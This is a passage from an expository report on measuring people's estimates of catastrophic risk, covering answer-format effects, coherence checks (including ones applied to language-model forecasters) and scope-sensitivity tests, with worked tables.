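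Carelessness also biases answers near the end of a percentage scale. Someone who means 0.1% can answer at most 0.1 percentage points too low, but can easily answer several points too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this the end-of-scale effect, after work by Baron and colleagues, and explains that it pushes estimates of low probabilities upwards. In the "1 in X" format, someone careless with zeros can err in either direction.

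Some people answer "50%" without estimating a probability. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many of them mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. Mandel and Irwin (2023) call this the "fifty-fifty blip". In their experiment with 1,202 people on communicating expert judgements, it was less of a problem when they presented probabilities as numbers, with or without words, than as words alone.

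Even a few such answers can distort an average. Suppose that 15 people in a group of 100 answer 50% to mean "no idea" and the other 85 answer 0.1%. The mean is about 7.6%, but the median is 0.1%. If a training session teaches the 15 to tick "don't know" instead, the mean of the remaining answers falls to 0.1%, and the organisers might report a large fall in concern although nobody's view of the danger has changed. Answers to the 2018 survey were similarly skewed. For extinction within 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean 16%, with 13% of people answering 50% or more. Some of them may really have thought extinction that likely, but the survey gives no way to tell them from people who had no idea.

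Instructions can make an answer of 50% less ambiguous. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means something is as likely to happen as not. Evaluators can also ask everyone who answers 50% whether they meant that or meant they didn't know.

Examples work partly as hints, because people reasonably assume that a researcher chose them for a purpose. A list running down to 1 in 10 million therefore suggests that very small answers are sensible. But examples also contain useful information. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that deaths from stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger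 said the answer is around 1 in 50,000.

This was only one person and one question, but the example raised her estimate at least fourteenfold and brought it much closer to the truth. It shows that examples of rare events do not always push answers down. The true probability of extinction is unknown, so nobody can tell whether the ten examples made the graduates' answers more accurate or less.

### How much the wording matters

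Small changes of wording sometimes make little difference. The 2018 survey asked some people how likely humans were to "go extinct" and others how likely they were to "be wiped out", and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. But the answers varied so much that, if the groups were about equal in size, the survey would probably have missed any difference of less than about six percentage points between their average estimates for the next 100 years.

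Results can also change when the wording stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes studies from 2017 in which Spencer Greenberg asked the same question of different samples of more than 200 people on the same website. One sample gave a median of 1%, while another gave a median at least 10,000 times lower. This may happen because answers cluster at a few values. If 51% of a sample answers 1% or more and everyone else gives a tiny number, the median is 1%, but it falls to a tiny number if a few more people in the next sample give one. Evaluators should therefore look at the whole distribution before treating a shift in the median as a change of opinion.

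The answer options matter too. Greenberg offered eighteen, six of them below 1%. In a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in four countries, Randle and Eckersley's lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so someone who believed the risk was one in a million could not report that. They labelled 2 in 10 a "Slight possibility". In their survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own number. The two surveys also differed in year and country, so the options may not explain all of the difference.

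AI researchers' answers also depend on wording. In a large 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. They asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. That is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Their 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Different people answered each version, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

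Naming a hazard can make people more likely to mention it. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of British adults would mention AI. When the polling company YouGov gave people a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI or robots. Climate change was more common in the open question (58%) than in the list (38%). Elsey and Moss suspect that some of these differences arose because most people in their survey named three causes, while most in YouGov's seem to have picked two. Naming more causes would raise the percentages in the open question, so it can't explain why AI's was lower. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may feel silly raising it themselves.

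### Running the test

An evaluator can use this sensitivity to test whether training helps people form a clearer idea of a risk. If it does, their answers should depend less on the format. Before and after the training, participants estimate the probability of the same hazard, with the same definition and deadline, once as a percentage and once as "1 in X". The evaluator checks whether the gap between the two answers shrinks.

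Both questions have to allow very small answers, so a box in which people can type "0.00001" is better than a slider that moves in whole percentages. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of how people in Scotland interpret avalanche warnings, acknowledges that its whole-number slider may have made it harder to give answers close to 1%, especially on a phone. In some cases, its participants gave lower estimates when asked how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche than when asked for a percentage chance.

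Both questions should include the same examples or none. To measure the effect of examples as well, the evaluator can randomly assign people to see them or not. In their research on COVID-19, Freeman and colleagues described five people and asked participants to estimate each one's chance of dying if infected. To isolate the effect of format, they randomly assigned each participant to answer as a percentage, as a number of deaths per 100 similar people, or as a number per 1,000. They then converted all the answers to percentages, so that any average difference between the groups would come from the format.

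The order of the questions should also be random, because the first answer can anchor the second. Leaving some time between them helps too. Otherwise participants may remember writing "1%" and convert it to "1 in 100", which tests only their arithmetic. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues provide a good model in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They ran seven surveys with 1,147 people, who answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys with the formats reversed.

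Their questions were about quantities, such as the future exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. One format asked for the probability of each of several ranges, and the other asked for the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% chance of not exceeding. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was only 0.26 when they gave probabilities, but 0.58 when they gave values. The format can therefore affect how well a test identifies good forecasters, as well as how high their estimates are. But the more reliable format also confused some participants, who gave values that didn't rise from the 5% level to the 95% level, as they logically must.

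For each participant, the evaluator converts both answers to ordinary probabilities and calculates:

Format gap = |log₁₀(percentage answer ÷ "1 in X" answer)|

The vertical bars mean the direction of the difference doesn't matter. A gap of 0 means the two answers are the same, and each additional point means they differ by another factor of ten. Unlike the Brier score, the logarithm keeps differences between tiny probabilities visible. The table shows a participant before training and three possible results afterwards.

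| Situation | Percentage answer | "1 in X" answer | Ratio | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Both answers rise tenfold | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Only the percentage rises | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4 |
| The answers move closer | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 1 |

An evaluator who asked only for percentages would see the same tenfold rise in the second and third rows. The "1 in X" answers show that the participant in the second row became more worried by either measure, while the one in the third row may only have learned to write a bigger percentage. In the last row, the percentage halved but the probability given as "1 in X" rose fiftyfold, so whether this participant appears more or less worried after the training depends on the format.

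The evaluator should calculate the gap between formats for each person before averaging. Suppose three people answer 10%, 1% and 0.1% in one format and 0.1%, 1% and 10%, respectively, in the other. The median is 1% both times, although two of the three changed their answer a hundredfold. The public survey's figures of 750,000 and 600,000 are ratios between group medians, so they don't measure how far a typical person's answers moved.

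Answers of zero need separate treatment because zero has no logarithm. In the tournament, about 3% to 6% of the extinction estimates were exactly zero, and the share was far higher in the 2018 survey. Dropping these people would remove many of the least worried participants. Replacing zero with an arbitrary small number is also risky, since choosing one in a billion instead of one in a million adds three points to the gap if the other answer is larger. It is better to ask anyone who answers zero whether they mean "impossible" or "too small to write down", and to ask the second group for their best guess. The evaluator can report the share who still say "impossible" separately.

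The study needs a control group that answers the same questions twice without the training, because practice alone might bring people's answers closer together. The control group also helps with the main estimates, because if both groups use the same format, the format alone can't explain why one group's estimates rose more than the other's. The format can still affect the size of that difference, so a rise in both formats is more convincing than a rise only in percentages. A few conversion questions, such as writing 1 in 2,000 as a percentage, would show whether the training improved people's thinking about the hazard or only their arithmetic.

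Forecasters can also be asked about small probabilities in formats other than percentages and "1 in X". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gave some people a year and asked how likely an event was by then, and gave others a probability and asked for the year. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's interest in asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower estimate. Karger said in 2024 that an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was finding some formats more accurate than others for low probabilities, but it had covered only a few hundred people and he did not know whether the result would last.

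### When the two answers agree

A small gap between the two answers is evidence that a person has a fairly stable estimate that doesn't depend on the question's format, but not that the estimate is right. People who adopt a trainer's figure can repeat it in both formats. A frightening film shown beforehand might raise both answers, and a misleading description of the hazard would affect both because both questions contain it.

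A participant's two answers can move closer together while one of them becomes less accurate. Suppose the true chance in the table is 1 in 1,000,000. Before training, the "1 in X" answer was exactly right and the percentage was 1,000 times too high. In the last row, the percentage is still 500 times too high, and the "1 in X" answer is now 50 times too high. If the true chance is instead 1 in 20,000, the same change makes both answers more accurate. In either case, the evaluator would see the gap fall from 3 orders of magnitude to 1.

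## Checking that a person's probabilities fit together

Besides comparing a person's answers to the same question in different formats, evaluators can check whether the person's answers to different questions contradict each other. An evaluator who knows how the events are related can do this without knowing how likely any of them is. For example, someone who thinks human extinction is more likely in the next 50 years than in the next 100 has made a mistake whatever the true risk, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

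### Five tests and one participant

Suppose the organisers of the training session ask a participant for nine probabilities. In the table, E is human extinction within 100 years, p is the yearly risk and n is the number of years. The four causes are AI, nuclear war, a pandemic and anything else.

| Test | Rule | The participant's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | P(E) + P(not E) = 100% | 2% + 97% = 99% | 1 point too low |
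| Shorter and longer periods | P(extinction within 50 years) ≤ P(E) | 3% and 2% | Fails by 1 point |
| Worse and milder outcomes | P(E) ≤ P(at least 10% of people die within 100 years) | 2% and 8% | Passes |
| Causes and total | Sum of P(E from each cause) = P(E) | 2.5% + 1.5% + 1.5% + 1.5% = 7%, against 2% | 5 points too high |
| Yearly and century risk | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = P(E), if p is constant | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%, against 2% | 7.5 points too high |

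The last rule holds because humanity survives the century only if it survives every year of it. The participant put the yearly risk at 0.1%, but a constant risk that adds up to 2% over a century is only about 0.02% a year.

To combine the failures into one score, the evaluator can look for the coherent set of answers closest to the participant's and measure how far away it is. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, use this measure:

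Incoherence = √(sum of (stated answer − nearest coherent answer)²)

| Question | Stated | Nearest coherent | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction within 100 years | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| No extinction within 100 years | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Extinction within 50 years | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| At least 10% of people die | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| Extinction from AI | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 |
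| Extinction from a pandemic | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Extinction from anything else | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 |

The squared changes add up to 5, so the score is √5, or about 2.2 percentage points. The score excludes the yearly figure because the rule for that figure depends on an extra assumption.

This score can make an inconsistency look minor just because the probabilities are small. If the participant thought every danger a thousand times less likely, the score would be a thousand times smaller, although the causes would still add up to 3.5 times the total. The evaluator should therefore also report that ratio, or its logarithm (0.54 here), which doesn't depend on how high the estimates are.

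### Answers that only look inconsistent

Some apparent failures result from how the questions are worded. The probabilities of extinction from each cause add up to the total probability only if each possible extinction is counted once. An AI system might start a nuclear war, which could be counted under both causes, so the question should ask for the main cause. It should also include "anything else" as an option, because otherwise a person's probabilities can correctly add up to less than the total.

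More than one catastrophe can happen if there are survivors, so the chance of at least one can be less than the sum of their probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a pandemic will kill at least 1% of people this century and a 30% chance that a war will. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%, not 70%. If they might be linked, any answer from 40% to 70% is coherent.

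The participant's yearly figure may not be a mistake either. Someone could expect AI to pose a risk of 0.1% a year for 20 years and none after that, which comes to about 2% for the century. The evaluator should ask whether people expect the risk to change, and apply the yearly test only to those who don't.

If the question describes the milder outcome as "10% of people die" instead of "at least 10%", some people will reasonably exclude extinction. Rounding to whole percentages can also put each answer off by half a point, so the sum of someone's estimates for four causes can differ from their stated total by up to 2.5 points without any real conflict.

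### Why separate causes add up to too much

The participant's four causes add up to far more than the total, which is a common pattern. Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more likely. In their theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

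s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

A description's "support" is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Suppose "extinction" has a support of 2 and "no extinction" has 98, so the judged probability of extinction is 2/(2 + 98), or 2%. "Extinction from AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or anything else" describes the same event, but it might remind people of more ways it could happen. If its support is 4, the judged probability rises to 4/102, or 3.9%. Judging each cause separately can raise the total further.

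People might instead take the list as a hint that the researcher considers those causes likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though people had no reason to take a digit from their own phone number as a hint.

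The theory also predicts that listing the ways an event might not happen lowers people's estimates of its probability. A trainer could therefore raise estimates of extinction by listing ways that humanity might die out, or lower them by listing ways it might survive, without telling people anything they didn't know. Both before and after the training, the evaluator should ask for the total probability of extinction without first mentioning any causes. Even then, training that mostly lists disasters may raise the total because people still remember the list.

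Detail doesn't always raise estimates. In one experiment, spelling out only weakly supported causes of death made students' estimates fall. The theory also implies that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Checking whether the two add up to 100% is the simplest test in the battery, and these results make it still worth including.

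### Whether incoherence matters

The oldest argument for coherence concerns bets. Suppose the participant will buy or sell bets at prices that match their stated probabilities. A bookmaker sells them four tickets for $7 in total, each paying $100 if humanity dies out from a different one of the four causes. The bookmaker then pays them $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out from any cause. If extinction happens, the two $100 payments cancel out, and if it doesn't, no ticket pays. The participant loses $5 either way. Nobody could collect on such a bet, but the example shows that the prices can't all be fair. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bookmaker can choose bets that guarantee a profit if and only if the stated probabilities are incoherent.

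Another argument for coherence doesn't involve betting. Like Predd and colleagues, the philosopher James Joyce proved (in 1998, for measures of accuracy that meet certain conditions) that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. The coherent answers nearest to this participant's have a total squared error 0.0005 lower than the original answers (on a scale where certainty is 1), whether humanity survives or dies out from any of the four causes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) also links coherence to calibration, because someone who is perfectly calibrated about rain but breaks the rules of probability when forecasting "no rain" must be miscalibrated about "no rain".

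The guarantee covers the set of answers as a whole, so an individual answer can still get worse. If humanity survives, raising the participant's estimate of extinction from 2% to 3% makes that answer less accurate, and the overall improvement comes from lowering the estimates for the separate causes.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reply that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles about the danger of repeatedly losing money through circular preferences, but none described anyone this had happened to. Of 1,036 articles on preferences that reverse when the question changes, only four measured the cost, and these found that people quickly learned to avoid most of it. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading. They also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of harm and received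 ten suggestions, only one of which seemed worth a closer look. They acknowledge that this lack of evidence doesn't prove that incoherence is harmless.

Arkes and colleagues' strongest example is about HIV. Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent. That person is much further from the truth than someone who incoherently gives 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to the opposite. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that about 330,000 people died because South Africa's government held a belief like the first person's.

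People in the trading experiments stopped reversing their preferences because they lost money within minutes and could try again. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about extinction, so the evidence about learning is less reassuring for catastrophes. Incoherence could also affect policy. If a precaution is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 5%, an official relying on the participant's answers would take it after adding up the causes (7%) but reject it after asking for the total (2%).

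### Whether coherent people are more accurate

The evidence is mixed on whether coherent people also tend to be accurate. If they do, evaluators could use coherence as a rough substitute for accuracy. Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that compared the two for an important decision. In that study, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The correlation between the consistency and accuracy of their beliefs was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

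Mellers and colleagues found a more positive result by comparing groups that differed greatly in accuracy: superforecasters from the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, less accurate forecasters from the same tournament, and undergraduates. These groups had 173, 75 and 92 people in the first survey, and 67, 90 and 186 in the second, six months later. In one problem, 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 9.504), or about 7.8%.

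| Share of people who answered correctly | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Refusing a test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Breast cancer problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Similar problem about an HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters also did well on the two silver standards. For consistency, they gave narrower ranges for what phrases such as "almost impossible" could mean, although they were no better at keeping a phrase's meaning the same across events. For discrimination, they put more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Within each survey, the correlations between coherence, consistency and discrimination ranged from 0.08 to 0.39. A combined score distinguished superforecasters from everyone else much better, with correlations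 of 0.46 and 0.60.

These results show that people who forecast well tend to reason well about probability, but the superforecasters had also worked in elite teams, while the other forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probability. Most of the coherence problems also supplied the numbers and tested whether people could use them. None required people to estimate the probabilities of several related catastrophes, so the study supports the battery above only indirectly.

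Collins and colleagues tested whether coherence can be used to decide whose judgments in a group deserve more weight. They reanalysed two experiments in which 58 students judged statements on 60 topics. For the first Moon landing, for example, students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The first two answers should add up to the third. The researchers then averaged the students' answers, giving less weight to less coherent ones. One of their formulas for the weight is e^(−β × incoherence), where a larger β gives incoherent answers less weight. At best, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with a simple average.

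Weighting people's answers by coherence worked better when related questions were far apart. People who know that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon will give consistent answers even with dozens of questions in between, but people who are guessing will often forget their earlier guess. When related questions came together, guessers could make their answers add up without knowing anything about the Moon. Students' coherence on the topic in question was also much more useful than their coherence on the other 59 topics.

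The other data came from 2,858 people who worked out probabilities from statistics about imaginary turtles. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%, because people needed the same rules to answer coherently as to answer correctly. But it sometimes made the results worse. Four people answered 50% to every question, so their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. With the strongest weighting, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 in one condition, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four people and give their answers a lot of weight. Confident people with false beliefs can cause the same problem.

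Neither explanation for the benefit applies fully to catastrophes. Some students knew who first walked on the Moon, but nobody knows whether humanity will die out this century, and the rules of probability can't supply the missing facts. Spacing the questions is still a good idea because participants then find it harder to adjust their numbers until they add up. The battery should also include more than one kind of test. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes a test that compares an event with its opposite, but fails one that adds up the probabilities of four separate causes, because the total is 200%. Someone who is certain that there will be no catastrophe passes every test.

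### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

Researchers who evaluate language models as forecasters also want to grade predictions before the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks and scored each failure by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, often failed. On more than half of the questions, its probabilities were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

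Some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. Across models, inconsistency on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Researchers could add the conditional check to the battery for people. It requires that P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B), so if the participant gives nuclear war a 20% chance and thinks it would cause extinction in 1% of cases, extinction from nuclear war should get 0.2%, not 1.5%.

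Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 newer models 14 related questions about the next day's return on a stock, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Better models may simply do better on both measures, and some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data.

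Andrews and Sarkar also found that the most coherent model became less coherent when the request mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning. When it received all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. In contrast to the poor results elsewhere, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two consistency checks. But models that do well on one kind of check may do badly on another. In English-language tests, *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models wrongly rated two events together as likelier than one of them alone in only 0% to 10% of cases, but got the order of larger and smaller doses wrong in 28% to 33%.

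Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a model that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it wrong.

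Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to correct inconsistent forecasts from a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the answers, without special training, made them fully consistent but worsened the score by 4.0%. A model trained to read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts before revising them did best, improving the score by 9.3% and reducing inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

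The same distinction may matter when training people. If a trainer tells participants that their probabilities for separate causes must add up to their total, they could comply by changing a few numbers without thinking about the hazards. Asking them why their answers disagree might lead them to notice a danger they had forgotten or counted twice. An evaluator can check for this by including a test that the trainer never mentioned. If participants improve only on the rule they practised, they have probably learned little beyond that rule.

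### Why a uniform rise passes every test

The participant's nearest coherent answers would still fit together if each danger were five times as likely. The probability of extinction would rise from 3% to 15%, both within 50 years and within 100 years, and the probability that at least 10% of people die would rise from 8% to 40%. Extinction from AI would rise from 1.5% to 7.5%, and extinction from each of the other three causes from 0.5% to 2.5%. The four causes would still add up to the total, the milder catastrophe would still be more likely than extinction, and the probability of no extinction would fall from 97% to 85% to match. Only the yearly figure would have to rise by slightly more than a factor of five, from 0.030% to 0.162%.

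This is a uniform rise, an increase in concern by about the same factor for every hazard, whatever the evidence on each. A person could give these answers because they had good reason to think every danger five times more likely, or only because the session had frightened them. Answers that divided every probability by five would also pass the tests.

If all of the participant's original, incoherent answers rose fivefold, the probabilities of the causes would still add up to 3.5 times the total, but the distance score would rise from 2.2 to 11.2 percentage points. An evaluator using only that score would conclude that the session had made the participant less coherent, and that a session that reassured everyone had made them more coherent.

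## Checking that concern grows with the size of the risk

A person whose probabilities are coherent may still offer the same $20 to prevent a thousand deaths as to prevent a million. Coherence checks miss this because they require only that a broader event be at least as likely as a narrower one inside it. A scope test can detect it by changing the size of a danger, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much people's responses change.

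A danger can be larger because it would harm more people, because it is more probable or because it lasts longer. Evaluators should test these separately, since the right response can differ. Duration needs the most care because the right increase in a person's estimate depends on the yearly chance. If a catastrophe has a constant 0.01% chance of happening each year, its chance is about 0.1% over ten years and 1% over a hundred, so the estimate should rise almost tenfold. If the yearly chance is 3%, those chances are 26% and 95%, and the estimate should rise less than fourfold. The amount a person would pay for protection may follow neither pattern. Someone who discounts future benefits at 5% a year would pay only about 2.6 times as much for a century of protection as for a decade of it.

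### Comparing groups or asking one person twice

In what economists call an external scope test, an evaluator asks one group how much they would pay to prevent a thousand deaths and another group how much they would pay to prevent a million. In an internal test, the same people answer both questions. Internal tests are easier to pass because people notice that only the number has changed. Having offered $20 to prevent a thousand deaths, they can see that offering $20 to prevent a million would look odd. In an external test, people asked about a million deaths decide what preventing them is worth without knowing that others were asked about a thousand.

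One questionnaire can provide both tests if the evaluator randomly chooses which size each person sees first. Comparing first answers across people gives the external test, and comparing each person's two answers gives the internal one. People who pass only the internal test can tell which danger is larger when they see both, but they probably haven't settled on what preventing either is worth. This is a serious limitation outside the survey because news reports usually describe one catastrophe at a time.

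### Measuring the slope

To compare results across studies, the evaluator needs a measure that doesn't depend on the units. The usual one comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the responses and sizes:

log(response) = a + b × log(size)

The slope, b, which economists call the scope elasticity, is 0 if people respond the same way to every size and 1 if doubling the size doubles the response. With only two sizes, b is the logarithm of the ratio of the responses divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the sizes. The table shows what three people would pay for programmes that prevent different numbers of deaths.

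| Deaths prevented | Slope 0.1 | Slope 0.1, every answer ten times higher | Slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| 10,000 | $13 | $126 | $79 |
| 100,000 | $16 | $158 | $631 |
| 1,000,000 | $20 | $200 | $5,012 |

When the number of deaths rises a thousandfold, the payment doubles at a slope of 0.1 and rises about 500-fold at a slope of 0.9. The middle column has the same slope as the one to its left. Multiplying every response by ten adds 1 to a (using base-10 logarithms) and leaves b unchanged. A training session that made people ten times more concerned about everything, or ten times less, would therefore not change the slope, so the test cannot show whether the overall level of concern is right.

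The method of analysis can also produce a slope that people's answers don't support. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten environmental studies in which people chose between packages with different features and prices. Four of the studies used a formula that assumes value is proportional to size, which fixes the slope at 1 whatever people think. An evaluator should use a formula that allows the slope to vary.

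### The bird study

The best-known external test followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected the government to use surveys to put a price on the damage to nature, and it paid for research into whether such surveys work. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) surveyed 1,205 adults recruited at two shopping malls in Georgia. They were asked how much their households would pay, through higher prices, for covers to stop migrating waterfowl from landing in ponds of waste oil. Each person read one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the covers would save each year.

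| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The slope of the means from the smallest number to the largest is about 0.02, and the slope of the medians is zero. Individual answers varied a lot, so the study could have missed a small effect. But given the reported spread, the true mean for 200,000 birds was probably at most about 1.6 times the mean for 2,000, which would make the slope at most about 0.1.

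The researchers excluded 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or offered nothing as a protest against the question. Looser and stricter exclusion rules led to much the same conclusion. In a companion experiment on oil spills, people offered no more to limit the damage from all spills than from small ones alone. The amounts depended heavily on the question format. When asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% of people said yes, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered that much. People offered no more for the larger programme in either format.

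Exxon had an obvious interest in these results. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in 2010 that the company did not influence what the team studied or how, and Desvousges recalled expecting the survey to pass. Carson, who defends such surveys in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, traces much of the criticism to research and testimony that oil and chemical companies paid for. He also argues that people are unlikely to be generally insensitive to scope. Boyle came to think that external tests are too demanding, since shoppers can see the alternatives side by side.

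Later results support part of Carson's case. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites a review by Burrows and colleagues in which 27 of 59 studies of the value people place on nature they don't use themselves failed an external test. In Chung's experiment, people watched a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon rainforest, either in a virtual-reality headset or as an ordinary video, and said what they would pay to protect 20% of the forest and 50% of it. The slopes were 0.59 with the headset and 0.58 with the video. Each person valued both programmes, which made this an easier test than the bird study. No group read a plain description, so the experiment can't show that either presentation improved people's answers.

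### Small probabilities and better displays

Surveys about people's own safety are closer to the problem of rare catastrophes, because they ask about small changes in probability. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's workshop volume *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), Krupnick and colleagues describe a survey by Hammitt and Graham on car air bags. People would pay only 23% more for an air bag that cut their risk of death by 10 in 10,000 than for one that cut it by 5 in 10,000, a slope of 0.30. They would pay 6% more for a cut of 15 in 10,000 than for a cut of 10 in 10,000, a slope of 0.14.

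This was partly because many people couldn't compare small probabilities. In the same survey, 32% did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Hammitt and Graham tried comparing each risk to a number of minutes in a year (20 in 100,000 is about 105 minutes), but this did not make people's payments more sensitive to the size of the risk.

Pictures were more promising. The same EPA volume contains preliminary results from a telephone survey in which Corso, Hammitt and Graham asked 1,104 Americans about a side-impact air bag. Some were told it would cut their yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others were told it would cut the risk from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, twice the reduction. Before the call, the researchers had mailed three-quarters of the respondents either a risk ladder with a linear scale, a risk ladder with a logarithmic scale, or a large sheet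 with 25,000 dots.

| Display | People | Payment for the larger cut ÷ payment for the smaller | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Linear ladder | 288 | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 264 | 1.65 | 0.72 |
| 25,000 dots | 275 | 1.92 | 0.94 |

The dots appear to restore almost exact proportionality, but the groups were small. Each slope has a margin of error of nearly ±0.6, and the difference between the group shown dots and the group shown no display falls just short of conventional statistical significance. In the final version of the study, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) found that the amount people would pay rose with the size of the risk reduction for all three displays but not without one, and was consistent with proportionality for the logarithmic ladder and the dots. The effect doesn't seem to hold for every risk. In a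 later survey about cardiac arrest outside hospital, people who saw an array of dots would pay less for the larger reduction than for the smaller one.

### Trying to make donors sensitive to scope

Another approach is to change the order of the questions. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) first asked donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. This greatly increased donations to the group. Hsee and colleagues argued that donors start out insensitive to the number of people, but then try to be consistent with the amount they named for one.

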